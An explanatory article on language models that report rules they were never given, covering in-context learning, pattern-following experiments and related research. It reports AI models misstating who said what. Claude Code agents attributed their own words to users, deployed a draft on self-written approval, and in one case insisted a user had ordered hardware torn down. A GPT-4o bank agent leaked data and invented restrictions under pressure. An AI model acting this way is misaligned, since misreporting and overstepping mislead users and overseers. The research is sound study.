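# Confabulated constraints in language models: when a model reports a rule it was never given

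## What does it mean for a model to report a rule it was never given?

A confabulated constraint, or invented rule, is a rule that a language model reports being given when the text available to it contains only a pattern. Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, reply by continuing the text they receive. Over a long conversation, their replies can settle into habits of format, length or tone. An invented rule appears when the user asks about such a habit and the model reports an instruction instead of describing the habit.

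In this constructed example, a developer builds a gardening assistant on a language model and gives it only one instruction, "You are a helpful gardening assistant." A user asks five questions, about tomatoes, slugs, compost, pruning and frost, and never mentions format. Each answer happens to consist of three bullet points and a closing question, such as "Would you like a planting calendar?" The user then asks, "What rules are you following when you write these answers?" and the model replies, "You asked me to use three bullet points and to finish with a question."

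That reply describes the bullets and closing questions accurately, but the words "You asked me" are false because the conversation contains no such request.

### What the model has in front of it

Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* describes a model's context as "all the text a language model can reference when generating a response". This includes the user's messages, the results of any tools the model has used, such as the text of a web page, and the system prompt. The system prompt is text that the developer or provider places before the conversation, and the user often cannot see it.

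The model's own earlier replies are also in the context. In the basic arrangement, the model keeps nothing between turns, so the developer's software resends the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls this interface "stateless". OpenAI's *conversation state* likewise tells developers to append the model's last output to the next input. By the sixth question, the gardening assistant's input therefore includes five consecutive answers with three bullets each.

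The model may not have written those earlier replies itself. Anthropic lets developers insert "synthetic assistant messages", so a researcher can create a scripted history by writing five three-bullet answers by hand and presenting them to the model as its own.

Only some of the text in a model's context counts as an instruction. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, ranks messages by source (OpenAI, 2025). System messages from OpenAI outrank messages from the developer, which outrank messages from the user. The model's own replies are at the bottom with tool results, under the heading "No Authority". OpenAI has since reorganised the document, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". Under that ranking, the model's replies with three bullets don't amount to an instruction,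 whether there are five of them or fifty.

### Where a claimed rule can come from

When a model names a rule, the context may support the claim in one of three ways or not at all. The table applies each possibility to the gardening assistant.

| Origin of the rule | What the context holds | An accurate report |
|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | The user wrote, "Three bullets per answer, please." | "You asked for three bullets." |
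| Implied by something stated | The user wrote, "I'm pasting each answer into a slide with room for three points." | "Your slides have room for three points, so I keep to three." |
| Inferred from a pattern | Five answers have three bullets, and nobody has mentioned format. | "My answers so far have had three bullets, so I've carried on that way." |
| No support | There is no request, and the answers vary in format. | "I have no rule about bullets." |

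A rule counts as stated only if someone entitled to give it has put it into words. That person is often not the user. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial of a career-reflection agent whose system prompt told it to ask one question at a time and to collect at least fifteen responses per session. The trial team wrote those rules, so if the agent reported them to a participant, the report would be true. The sentence "Answer in three bullets" on a web page does not create a stated rule if the page's author has no authority over the conversation, which is normally the case. A model's own announcement that it will stick to three bullets from now on does not create one either, unless the user adopts it.

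Implied rules are less clear. OpenAI gives the example of a user who lifts the default against swearing by asking the model to speak like a realistic pirate. The user never mentioned swearing, but the model can still point to the sentence that permits it. With only a pattern to go on, the model has no such sentence to cite. Some hard cases fall in between. If the gardener writes "These are great, keep going" after the fifth answer, that might endorse the three bullets or only the advice about frost. A careful model would cite the remark and say how it interpreted it.

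An inferred rule and an invented one can start from the same five replies and differ only in how the model explains where the rule came from. "I've kept to three bullets because the earlier answers had three" is an honest inference, while "You asked me to" is an invention. "My rule is three bullets" could be either, since people use "rule" for habits as well as orders, so it would be unfair to count that answer as an error before asking the model who set the rule.

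A reported rule with no support in the replies is a simpler kind of fabrication. If the assistant says, "You told me to avoid Latin plant names," but its answers are full of them, the user can see at once that something is wrong. An invented rule is harder to catch when it describes a real regularity in the replies, because a user who checks will find that they all follow it. Such a rule can also get past a formal grader. *PRISM* (2026), which presents a method for recovering a model's instructions from its internal activity, counts a reported rule as grounded if the model's reply shows a constraint of that type. The three-bullet request would pass by that standard.

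Nobody has directly measured how often models report a pattern as if it were a request. *StateWise* (2026) reports a related error: when a small model listed its current constraints, it included some that were "hallucinated from task content".

### Keeping to a pattern can be sensible

The gardening assistant does nothing wrong by giving its sixth answer in three bullets, like the first five. A user who has read five such answers and asks another question has given some evidence, though weak, that the format suits them. OpenAI tells its models to look beyond the literal wording of instructions to "contextual cues, background knowledge, and user history", and where the user's intent is unclear, to make a safe guess and state the assumption. Many people put up with a format they would never have chosen, so the model should treat its guess as tentative, but it can still go on using bullets.

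OpenAI comes close to drawing the relevant distinction in its latest Model Spec, published on October 29, 2026 and introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), in the German trade press, summarises the new section on context: a model should keep what the user said apart from what the model concluded, and should not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference. Preferences that the model infers from context may never override explicit instructions of the same or a higher rank. These rules describe intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

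The rule about rank shows why the origin matters even when the behaviour is harmless. Suppose the gardener now writes, "Explain grafting in detail." If three bullets are only the model's guess, the new request takes priority and the answer can run to a page. If the model treats three bullets as the user's standing order, it may squeeze grafting into three bullets to satisfy two instructions from the same person. This argument follows from how the ranking works, and no experiment supports it. The effect on people is easier to see. A user cannot sensibly withdraw a request they never made, and a developer who believes the model's account may spend an afternoon searching the system prompt for a line that does not exist.

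### Other things that look like invented rules

Models also break rules that they do have. *Semantic Gravity Wells*, a January 2026 paper, opens with a user who asks for the capital of France and adds that the answer must not contain the word "Paris". The paper reports that models answer "Paris" remarkably often. The gardening assistant has a different problem, because its behaviour perfectly matches a rule that does not exist. A test that scores only whether replies obey a list of rules will detect the first problem but miss the second.

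A confabulated constraint also differs from an ordinary factual mistake. Calling slugs insects is an error about the world, which can be corrected with a zoology textbook. "You asked me to use three bullets" is a claim about the conversation, and the model has just read all the text needed to correct it.

Some habits come from training, the process that shapes a model before any user talks to it. Bullets and closing offers are well-known examples. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant was meant to reduce "bullet-heavy responses", and a March update to its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, cut down on teaser phrases such as "If you want…". A habit can also shape most of a reply. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) found that a single template, built from moves such as paraphrasing, validating and advising, fitted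 many replies to people seeking emotional support: 68.9% of those from GPT-4o, 82.9% from Llama 3.3 and 59.9% from Qwen3. In the replies it fitted, the template covered more than four fifths of the text. Three companies built these models separately, so the shared template seems more likely to come from training than from any one conversation.

A model that says "I tend to write in bullets because of my training" may be right or wrong about the cause, but it has not claimed that anybody asked for bullets. It invents a rule if it says "you told me to" when nobody did. Training and context can also reinforce each other in forming a habit. Training may produce the gardening assistant's first three-bullet answer, and having that answer in the context may then make the next four more likely to use the same format. Separating these influences requires changing the earlier replies and checking whether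 the later ones change, because the transcript alone is not enough.

A user is most likely to be misled by a correct report of text that the user cannot see. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found this line in the system prompt of an agent called OpenCode: "You MUST answer concisely with fewer than 4 lines". If OpenCode tells a programmer that it was instructed to be brief, the programmer might well wrongly suspect that it made up the instruction. OpenCode uses a different prompt for Claude models that omits the four-line limit, so a report of that limit could be true or false depending on which model OpenCode is running. Developers can also be unaware of text in the prompt. Anthropic documents that, for some Claude models, its software adds a note to the system prompt stating how much text the context can hold, and the developer never sends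 that note.

In the constructed example, the user can easily check the model's claim, because "You asked me" refers to the user's own messages. If the model had said "My instructions call for three bullets," the user could not have checked, because that requires searching the full context, including the system prompt.

The visible conversation can also include text that is no longer in the model's context. OpenAI notes that when a conversation outgrows what the model can process, ChatGPT keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain. If the gardener did ask for three bullets months ago, that first message might have dropped out of the context while the three-bullet answers remained. "You asked me to" would then be true, even though the model could no longer read the request.

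### Why "confabulation"

The word "confabulation" comes from the study of memory disorders. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines it as "the generation of false memories without intention to deceive". *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient with frontal brain damage who said he had been married for four months when it had been 30 years. When asked how he could then have four children, he said they were adopted, which was also false. Henry was sincere, and was filling gaps in his memory with guesses that seemed plausible to him.

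Two features of human confabulation make the word a good fit for invented rules. First, according to *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, most confabulations consist largely of habits, repeated events and over-learned information that the patient mistakes for a specific episode. The gardening assistant does something very similar when it reports a repeated format as a single request. Second, the term is not limited to illness. *What I make up when I wake up* applies it to sincere but false explanations of one's own behaviour, which are common in healthy people.

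A reported rule may be confabulated even if it is true. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that a confabulated memory is one that lacks a proper causal link to the past, so it can be true by luck. The gardener's vanished first message is an awkward case for that view, because the lost request did cause the bullets that the model still reads. Whether a constraint is confabulated depends on what the context holds, so the model's claim about the vanished message counts as confabulated although it is true.

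When applied to a model, "confabulation" describes a kind of error. It does not imply that the model remembers anything, believes its own account or feels sure of it. "Without intention to deceive" is a judgement that clinicians make about patients. Using the word for models does not establish that they are sincere, but an invented rule alone is not evidence that a model is lying. The usual explanation of Henry's answers also does not apply to the gardening assistant. Henry had lost the memories he needed, whereas the assistant had all five of the user's questions in its context when it said that one of them contained a request.

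## How can a repeated pattern steer a model as an instruction does?

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, picks one and adds it to the text. Instructions and patterns both change those probabilities. The instruction "Use three bullets" makes a third bullet more likely. Five earlier answers with three bullets each can have the same effect, so the gardening assistant can give its sixth answer three bullets even though nobody asked for three.

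A model can pick up a task from examples in its context, with no further training, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) describe a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo, Chile with Santiago and France with Paris, and ends with Egypt. The expected answer is Cairo, just as it would be after the instruction "Map a country to its capital city", even though the pairs never state the task.

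### Repetition makes more repetition likely

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of how repetition steers a model in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*. They repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in the context of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. With enough repetitions, the probability that the model gave to "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. Repeating strings of random words had the same effect, so the repeated text doesn't have to mean anything.

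Two replies in a real conversation rarely share whole sentences, so a further experiment by Yan and colleagues is closer to the gardening case. They kept only two tokens fixed in each repeated sentence and replaced the rest with random ones. When the two fixed tokens were adjacent, a few repetitions raised the probability of the second from about 0 to 0.4. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. The answers about slugs and frost share little except line breaks, bullet marks and a closing question, but on this account those are enough for the model to start repeating the pattern.

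Models probably learn to follow repeated patterns because ordinary text is repetitive. In 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, Yan and colleagues found that the more often a word had already appeared in a passage, the more likely it was to appear again. A model that learns to predict such text learns to expect repetition.

Following a repeated pattern is often useful. Examples of multiple-choice questions led LLaMA-65B to answer with a letter instead of discussing the question, even after the researchers had blanked out the content of the example questions and options. The repeated labels were enough to show the model the format. The same tendency can also mislead a model. When the researchers rearranged five examples so that D was always the right answer, but gave no instruction to prefer D, accuracy on questions whose answer was D rose from 60% to 77%, and accuracy on the others fell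 from 64% to 58%.

Later work found that a single appearance can be enough. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that a model becomes more likely to produce any token already in its prompt, even a random one, and calls this "contextual entrainment". Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences across 26 models. Placing false statements such as "Tokyo is part of France" before a question about Tokyo cut the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79% to 22%. Accuracy fell only to 55% in the version with instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Across three model families, instruction tuning reduced the average loss of accuracy by 40% to 70% but never eliminated it.

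The effect persists in larger models, but it changes. Liu and Chu found that the boost for an exactly repeated sentence shrinks a little with size, while the boost for other sentences on a similar topic grows. They conclude that small models rely more on literal tokens, and large ones more on topic and style. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, tested two older model families with up to 13 billion parameters. In one family, the pull of a false statement fell fourfold from the smallest model to the largest, while the pull of a random word more than doubled. The two papers disagree about false statements, whose pull rose slightly with size in Liu and Chu's models, but one paper measured whole sentences and the other single tokens. A three-bullet format is a matter of style, so neither result gives much reason to expect the gardening habit to fade in a larger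 model.

### Heads that copy and heads that carry a task

Part of the mechanism is known. Language models contain attention heads, small components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the context and A appears again, a type called the induction head finds that earlier B and makes the model more likely to produce it next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads do more than copy literally and are a major source of in-context learning in general, including in large models.

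Literal copying can't explain Cairo, though, because that word is not in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified a small set of heads that carry a function vector, a compact numerical summary of a task such as "country to capital". When researchers add this vector to the model's internal activity on an unrelated prompt, the model performs the task there too.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads by disabling each kind in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Without the function-vector heads, the models became much worse at learning from examples. In models above 1 billion parameters, disabling induction heads did little more harm than disabling random heads, as long as the researchers left on any that also carried function vectors. Earlier work had not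 separated the overlapping heads, and had mostly measured learning differently, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Copying may still matter during training, since many function-vector heads started out as induction heads.

A model can therefore pick up something more abstract than a string of tokens, so it could plausibly pick up "three bullets, then a question" as a format. Davidson and colleagues came close to testing whether a model then represents the format in the same way as an instruction. They extracted function vectors for the same tasks twice, once from examples and once from written instructions. Of the 20 most important heads in each case, only 7 were the same in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and only 4 in the 8-billion ones. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, although in some models doubling one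 vector did about as well.

A pattern and an instruction can therefore produce the same answer through partly different mechanisms. That study used tasks with short answers, and the amount of overlap might differ for the format of a long reply.

### A model's own replies as examples

In a conversation, the examples are usually the model's own earlier replies. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, studied models working through tasks step by step, such as navigating a maze. When a model wrote the tenth token of a reply, for example, it attended unusually strongly to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. As the conversation grew, the model attended more to those replies and less to the system prompt, while its attention to the user's messages stayed roughly level.

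Wan and colleagues then cleared the history at intervals, keeping only the latest exchange. Over eight tasks, the average score of Qwen3-8B rose from 54.4 with the full history to 68.9, and that of GPT-4o-mini from 64.6 to 71.1. Clearing the history deletes more than the model's own words, so these gains alone don't prove that its replies had lowered the scores. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a cleaner comparison, which removed only the assistant's past replies from conversations where a user reveals a maths problem piece by piece. Accuracy partly recovered. In some conversations, a detail the model had invented early on carried through several turns to a wrong final answer.

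*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) introduces an even finer method for finding out which assistant replies matter most. The method changes one reply at a time and replays the user's recorded messages. For the gardening assistant, that would mean rewriting a single three-bullet answer as a paragraph.

### When the pattern contradicts an instruction

Camassa and Shiller (2026) put patterns and instructions in conflict in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. Each test conversation opened with a standing request from the user, for example to answer every question with "USA". In the scripted history that followed, the assistant answered between 1 and 50 questions with "EU" instead. The user then asked one more question, and the model wrote its own reply. "USA" counted as following the instruction and "EU" as following the pattern.

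Camassa and Shiller used 13 models and 16 instructions. Five instructions called for a fixed output, such as "The earth is round" when the scripted replies in the history were "The earth is flat". Eight called for a fuller task, such as translating each question into Russian when the scripted replies were in French, or writing code in JavaScript when they were in Python. They used the other three in a follow-up with only three models. They tested each combination of model and instruction at twelve history lengths, with 35 sets of questions at each length.

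On average, the models followed the instruction in 27% of trials with fixed outputs and 43% of trials with fuller tasks. In the table, "switch" means the number of scripted replies at which a model's rate of following instructions first dropped to 50% or lower.

| Model | Fixed outputs: average | Switch | Fuller tasks: average | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
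| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
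| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

On fixed outputs, the rate at which models followed the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%. Eight of the thirteen models switched to the pattern after one or two scripted replies. Llama 3.3 70B never switched, and it still followed the instruction 95% of the time after 50 replies. Camassa and Shiller can't explain these differences. Hermes-4 also has 70 billion parameters but averaged 2%, so size isn't the reason. They also found no significant correlation between results on fixed outputs and scores on two standard benchmarks of general ability.

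OpenAI's Model Spec gives a model's own earlier replies no authority, yet here the model regularly follows the pattern in those replies instead of a direct request from the user. In that limited sense, a pattern can steer a model more strongly than an instruction does.

How often models followed an instruction depended on what it asked for. They stuck to "I love being helpful" in 32% of trials and to "I hate being helpful" in 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 showed by far the largest gap, following instructions that agreed with its training or with the facts 87% of the time and the opposite ones 6%. Training on human preferences also raised OLMo's average on fuller tasks from 4% to 22%, but a later stage of reinforcement learning did not raise it further.

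Reasoning before the answer helped much more, at least in the two models that Camassa and Shiller tested this way. Hermes-4 went from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on fuller tasks, although it sometimes reached the instructed answer in its reasoning and then gave the other one. GPT-5.2 reached 64% on fixed outputs and 92% on fuller tasks. The paper gives its fixed-output average without reasoning as 10% in the main results and 17% in this comparison, but the improvement is large either way.

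The fuller tasks may have held up better because a model has to read a question to translate it, which it doesn't have to do to output "USA", or because translations vary from one reply to the next, while "EU" is always the same. The follow-up separated these two explanations. One instruction made the model read each question and classify it with one word, as science or humanities. Two others made it ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal or a random geography topic. Averaged over three models, the one-word classification scored 43%, barely above the 39% for "USA" against "EU", while the varied sentences scored 57% and 69%. Camassa and Shiller conclude that varying the output helps a model keep following the instruction, and that engaging with the question does not.

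That conclusion rests mainly on two models. GPT-5.2 rose from 17% on classification to 79% and 94% on the varied sentences, and Gemma-3 27B rose from 20% to about 40%. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 93% to 51% and 73%. If variety does weaken a pattern, the gardening assistant's habit should influence the model less than fifty identical replies would, because its answers share only their layout. But the habit also has less to overcome, since nobody has asked for a different layout.

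Two features of the design make the results hard to apply to ordinary conversations. Each extra scripted reply strengthens the pattern but also pushes the instruction further back, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The imaginary user also continues without complaint while the assistant disobeys up to fifty times. A human assistant in that position might well decide that the request no longer applied.

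*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested newer models, GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4, which kept at least 85% accuracy in every multi-turn coding condition. Accuracy fell further in database, action and maths tasks. In that test, users proposed changes to a task partway through. It didn't include a scripted pattern that conflicted with an instruction, so it can't show whether these models would resist a pattern of fifty "EU" replies.

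### A single sentence depends on what came before it

Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) give a reason to doubt that every regularity in the context works as a rule. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, they told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another and measured how it completed a sentence. They built 870 ordered pairs from 30 words and used "mouse" and "letter" to illustrate the averages.

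An explicit instruction to read "letter" as "mouse" raised the model's probability for "letter" as the ending of "The cat chased the tiny gray" from 0% to 59%.

Goworek and Dubossarsky then added one more sentence before the test, without telling the model why it was there. Some of these sentences used a word normally, as in "The mouse eats crumbs". Others used a word where it didn't belong, as in "The letter eats crumbs", which implies that "letter" now means a mouse. Without an instruction, the odd sentence had almost no effect, and the model showed no sign of adopting the new meaning. After an instruction, the effect depended on how the sentence related to the instruction.

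| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Relation | Effect on the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Reinforcing | Almost none |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The letter eats crumbs" | Contradicting | Reversed |
| Read "letter" as "mouse" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Competing | Reversed |
| Read "mouse" as "letter" | "The mouse eats crumbs" | Compatible | Weakened |

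Contextual entrainment might explain both reversals, because in each case the model came to favour the word it had just read. But it doesn't fit the compatible case, where "mouse" became less likely after a sentence containing "mouse". Goworek and Dubossarsky don't settle on a mechanism. They note that they tested only one model and that the 870 pairs are not independent, because they reuse the same 30 words.

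Even so, the experiment rules out the simplest version of the claim, because the same sentence can override an explicit instruction without establishing a rule of its own, at least in this model and task. A single example is also a very weak pattern. Yan and colleagues found that a pattern's effect grew with repetition, so five three-bullet answers could well establish a rule even though one example did not. How much a pattern steers a model seems to depend on how often it occurs, how uniform it is and what anyone has said about it, but researchers have yet to vary all three in one experiment.

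### Conventions that nobody states

People carry on unstated conventions all the time and would find a partner who didn't exhausting, so this behaviour is not always a defect. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) studies one such convention in a game where a builder stacks coloured blocks on a grid. A typical instruction asks for a stack of three green blocks and then for "a yellow stack" beside it. The sensible guess is that the yellow stack should also have three blocks. In an earlier study with the same materials, people made this guess without prompting or previous experience of the game.

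Bila and colleagues gave the models two partners. Pragmatic Pia left out a colour or a number only when the builder could recover it from the previous structure. Literal Lisa left out just as much, but the obvious guess was right in only 4 of her 12 incomplete instructions. After every turn the builder learned what the partner had wanted, so a good builder would keep making the obvious guess with Pia but grow wary of it with Lisa.

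Without any instruction, all three models usually applied the convention with Pia: GPT-5.1 in 98% of cases, Claude Opus 4.5 in 92.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 88.8%. With Lisa, GPT-5.1 dropped to 79% and Gemini to 70%, but Claude stayed at 92.4% despite repeated feedback that the guess was wrong. Claude's confidence fell by only 0.1 on a four-point scale.

In another version of the game, the models could ask for the missing detail. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question took away 5. A builder who always followed the convention would lose about 3 points on each of Lisa's incomplete instructions, while one who always asked would gain 5. Asking Pia only wasted points. GPT-5.1 almost never asked either partner anything, and got 73.1% of the structures right. Gemini asked Pia 11.75 questions on average and Lisa 12, while Claude asked Pia 8.5 and Lisa 9.5. Gemini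 and Claude were more accurate, at 85.6% and 89.4%, but they lost points by asking Pia many questions whose answers they could have guessed.

People distinguished more clearly between Lisa and Pia than the models did, even though their questions received no reply. The 40 participants who asked at least one question did so on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% with Pia. So the models' problem was less that they had a convention than that they failed to detect when a particular partner didn't share it. A gardener who accepts three bullets but wants a full page is in much the same position as Lisa.

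At the end of the confidence-rating version, Bila and colleagues asked the three models to compare their partners. All three falsely said that Lisa had left out information more often than Pia. The models had detected a real difference between the partners but misdescribed the conversation.

Camassa and Shiller came closest to testing for invented rules when they had models predict their next answer, but the models didn't have to say who had asked for what. Otherwise, these experiments measure what models do. Suppose a user asks for Russian, but the model switches to French after twenty scripted replies in French. If asked what the user wanted, it might correctly answer "Russian", or it might claim that the user had requested French. Its score for following instructions would be the same either way.

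## Have models been seen to turn patterns into rules, and what could explain it?

The evidence that models turn patterns into rules is fragmentary. Three published reasoning traces show a model trying to make sense of a pattern that contradicted its instructions, and some users report that a coding agent attributed its own writing to them. No published study counts invented rules in conversations that contain only a pattern, so the rate is unknown. There is much more research on related errors, and it helps in judging why a model might write "You asked me to" when nobody did.

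### Hermes-4 explains replies it never wrote

Camassa and Shiller published the three traces with their experiment, in which scripted replies contradict a user's instruction. All come from Hermes-4 70B, which can write out its reasoning before it answers.

In one of them, the user had asked for "I hate being helpful" as the answer to every question, but eight scripted replies had given "I love being helpful". Hermes-4 restated the request correctly and went through the replies in order. After the fourth it wrote, "Maybe the assistant is programmed to avoid negative statements". By the end it had dropped the "maybe" and wrote that "the assistant is programmed to respond positively", and it answered "I love being helpful".

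This explanation of those eight replies is false, because the experimenters wrote the replies. The system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", contained no policy on negative statements. Hermes-4 saw a pattern and assumed that a standing rule lay behind it. This comes close to inventing a rule, although Hermes-4 attributed the rule to the assistant's programming, not to the user, and mentioned it only in its reasoning.

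The supposed rule doesn't fit Hermes-4's own behaviour very well either. In the reversed version of this test, the scripted replies were "I hate being helpful". Without reasoning, Hermes-4 followed fixed-output instructions so rarely that it must have copied that sentence most of the time.

In another trace, the user had asked for every question to be translated into Russian, but 43 scripted replies had translated them into French. The new question was how many teeth an adult has. Hermes-4 quoted the request for Russian word for word more than once, but between those quotations it misreported the request, writing, "So the user is actually asking for the French translation, not Russian". It then went back to the instruction, considered that the assistant might be using French by mistake, concluded that the user "might have intended French", and answered in French.

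That final view is an open inference, because the user is imaginary and nobody can say what they meant. Telling the user "You asked for French" would be a different kind of error. Hermes-4 briefly made that error and then corrected it, so a model can quote the true request accurately and still misstate it for a sentence.

The remaining trace contains no invented rule. Hermes-4 called the scripted "EU" replies a mistake and resolved to answer "USA" in future, but then answered "EU". This is a reason for caution about the other two traces. If a model can reason its way to one answer and give another, the supposed ban on negative statements may have played no part in the reply that followed it.

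Camassa and Shiller picked these traces to illustrate failures, so the traces don't show how common such reasoning is, in Hermes-4 or in other models. The conversations also differ from the gardening assistant's in a way that could matter, because each contained a real instruction that the replies violated, which gave the model something to explain. Five answers with three bullets each don't need explaining, and a model might never speculate about them until a user asks.

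### Related errors

The reports closest to "You asked me to" concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), by the programmer Gareth Dwyer, describes two cases. In the first, Dwyer asked the agent for the five worst typos in a draft article. The agent found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the draft with the typos in it. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the second, the agent asked whether it should repeat a search for cheap flights, then answered as if it were Dwyer, adding small talk.

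Three months later, Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, added cases from other people. One user reported that Claude had written "Tear down the H100 too" (an H100 is an expensive AI chip) and then insisted that the user had given the order. Another found that Claude had asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as approval.

Dwyer suspected the harness, the software that runs the model and assembles its context. If that software labelled the model's own text as a user message, the model was accurately reporting a corrupted context when it said "that was your message", not confabulating. Other people doubted this because they had seen similar confusion with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website. The confusion also seemed to happen mostly when a conversation had nearly filled the context, so the cause might be the model or whatever the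 software does when space runs short.

Fabrications have been traced to software before. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examined an agent system in everyday use and traced all four of its documented fabrications to what the system had put into the context: error logs, out-of-date alerts and summaries without source labels. Four incidents in one system can't establish what went wrong in Claude Code. That would require checking the raw input that reached the model, and Dwyer's screenshots show only what the interface displayed.

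Whoever is right, these cases involve a sentence that was in the conversation but was attributed to the wrong speaker, such as "Please deploy." The gardening conversation contains no sentence about bullets that could have been misattributed.

Models also assume users have traits they never mentioned. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) introduced a test of this called MirageBench. It gave 12 models three facts about an imaginary user, typically a job and a hobby or two, and six tasks, such as choosing a $100 birthday gift or describing the user's apartment. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged how well the three facts supported each of 143,616 claims about the users. Depending on the model, between 35% and 49% of the claims rested on a stereotype or on nothing. A person who labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels agreed with the judge 95% of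 the time on whether a claim belonged in this group.

Those percentages are somewhat inflated, because the judge counted added details as over-inference even when the task required them, such as describing someone's apartment from only a job and a hobby. The rate ranged from 27% to 59% depending on the task. These details are also a different type of claim from an invented rule, which asserts that somebody said something. A dating profile that says its owner likes indie rock doesn't assert that the owner ever said so.

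The next step is more relevant to invented rules. Each model went back over its own response and marked the claims that the facts didn't support. Qwen3-8B marked 13% of its claims, while the judge marked 49%. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 20% and 45%. Still, every model was better than chance at ranking its own claims from well supported to unsupported. This means models can partly separate what a user told them from what they added, but they miss many of their additions. Sun and colleagues also found that the models that marked the least tended to over-infer the most, but with only 12 models that correlation is uncertain.

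A model under pressure can invent a restriction. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, had GPT-4o play a bank agent that had to help with billing but had no permitted way to open the billing records. They then removed its honest options one after another. As long as some remained, the agent used them, by leaking data or stepping out of its role, and in 360 turns it never faked a technical fault. When the experimenters blocked the leaks, it cited "audit restrictions" that its prompt did not contain. When they also removed the data and stopped it from stepping out of its role, it described a slow hand-off to a "billing module", although its prompt mentioned only a customer records screen that was still loading. Fabrications of this second kind appeared in six of eight 60-turn sessions at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token.

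The model was never given the audit restriction it reported, but the fabrication came from a conflict between instructions, and no pattern in the conversation suggested it. Rodríguez and colleagues call the fabrications spontaneous, which seems too strong, because at earlier levels of pressure they had already permitted "plausible explanations" and hinted at this kind of excuse. They also tested only GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

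*Phantom Merge* (2026) defines a mistake in which an agent asserts a user's real requirement as a fact about the item it chose. For instance, a user might ask for a hotel with a pool and be told that the chosen hotel has one, when the agent found no evidence of it. A model that invents a rule makes the reverse error by treating a fact about the replies as a request.

### A guess about what the user wants

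When a model describes its own habit as somebody's request, it may have inferred a preference and worded the inference badly. On this account, the gardening assistant takes the user's silence about format as approval, concludes that the user wants three bullets, and shortens this to "You asked me to."

Models do make such inferences. Hermes-4 made one about French, and in Bila and colleagues' block-building game, models filled in missing details using a convention no one had stated. MirageBench suggests that models draw conclusions about users from very little evidence. People also word their guesses carelessly. For example, a colleague who cut a report to one page may say "you wanted it short" when you never mentioned length.

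The last step is the weakest. Inferring what the user wants gives the model a reason to keep using bullets, but it could report that reason truthfully in about as many words. If the only problem is careless wording, a model asked "Did I say that, or did you work it out?" should answer that it worked it out. When Dwyer asked Claude Code much the same question, it stood by its claim, though the software may have been at fault.

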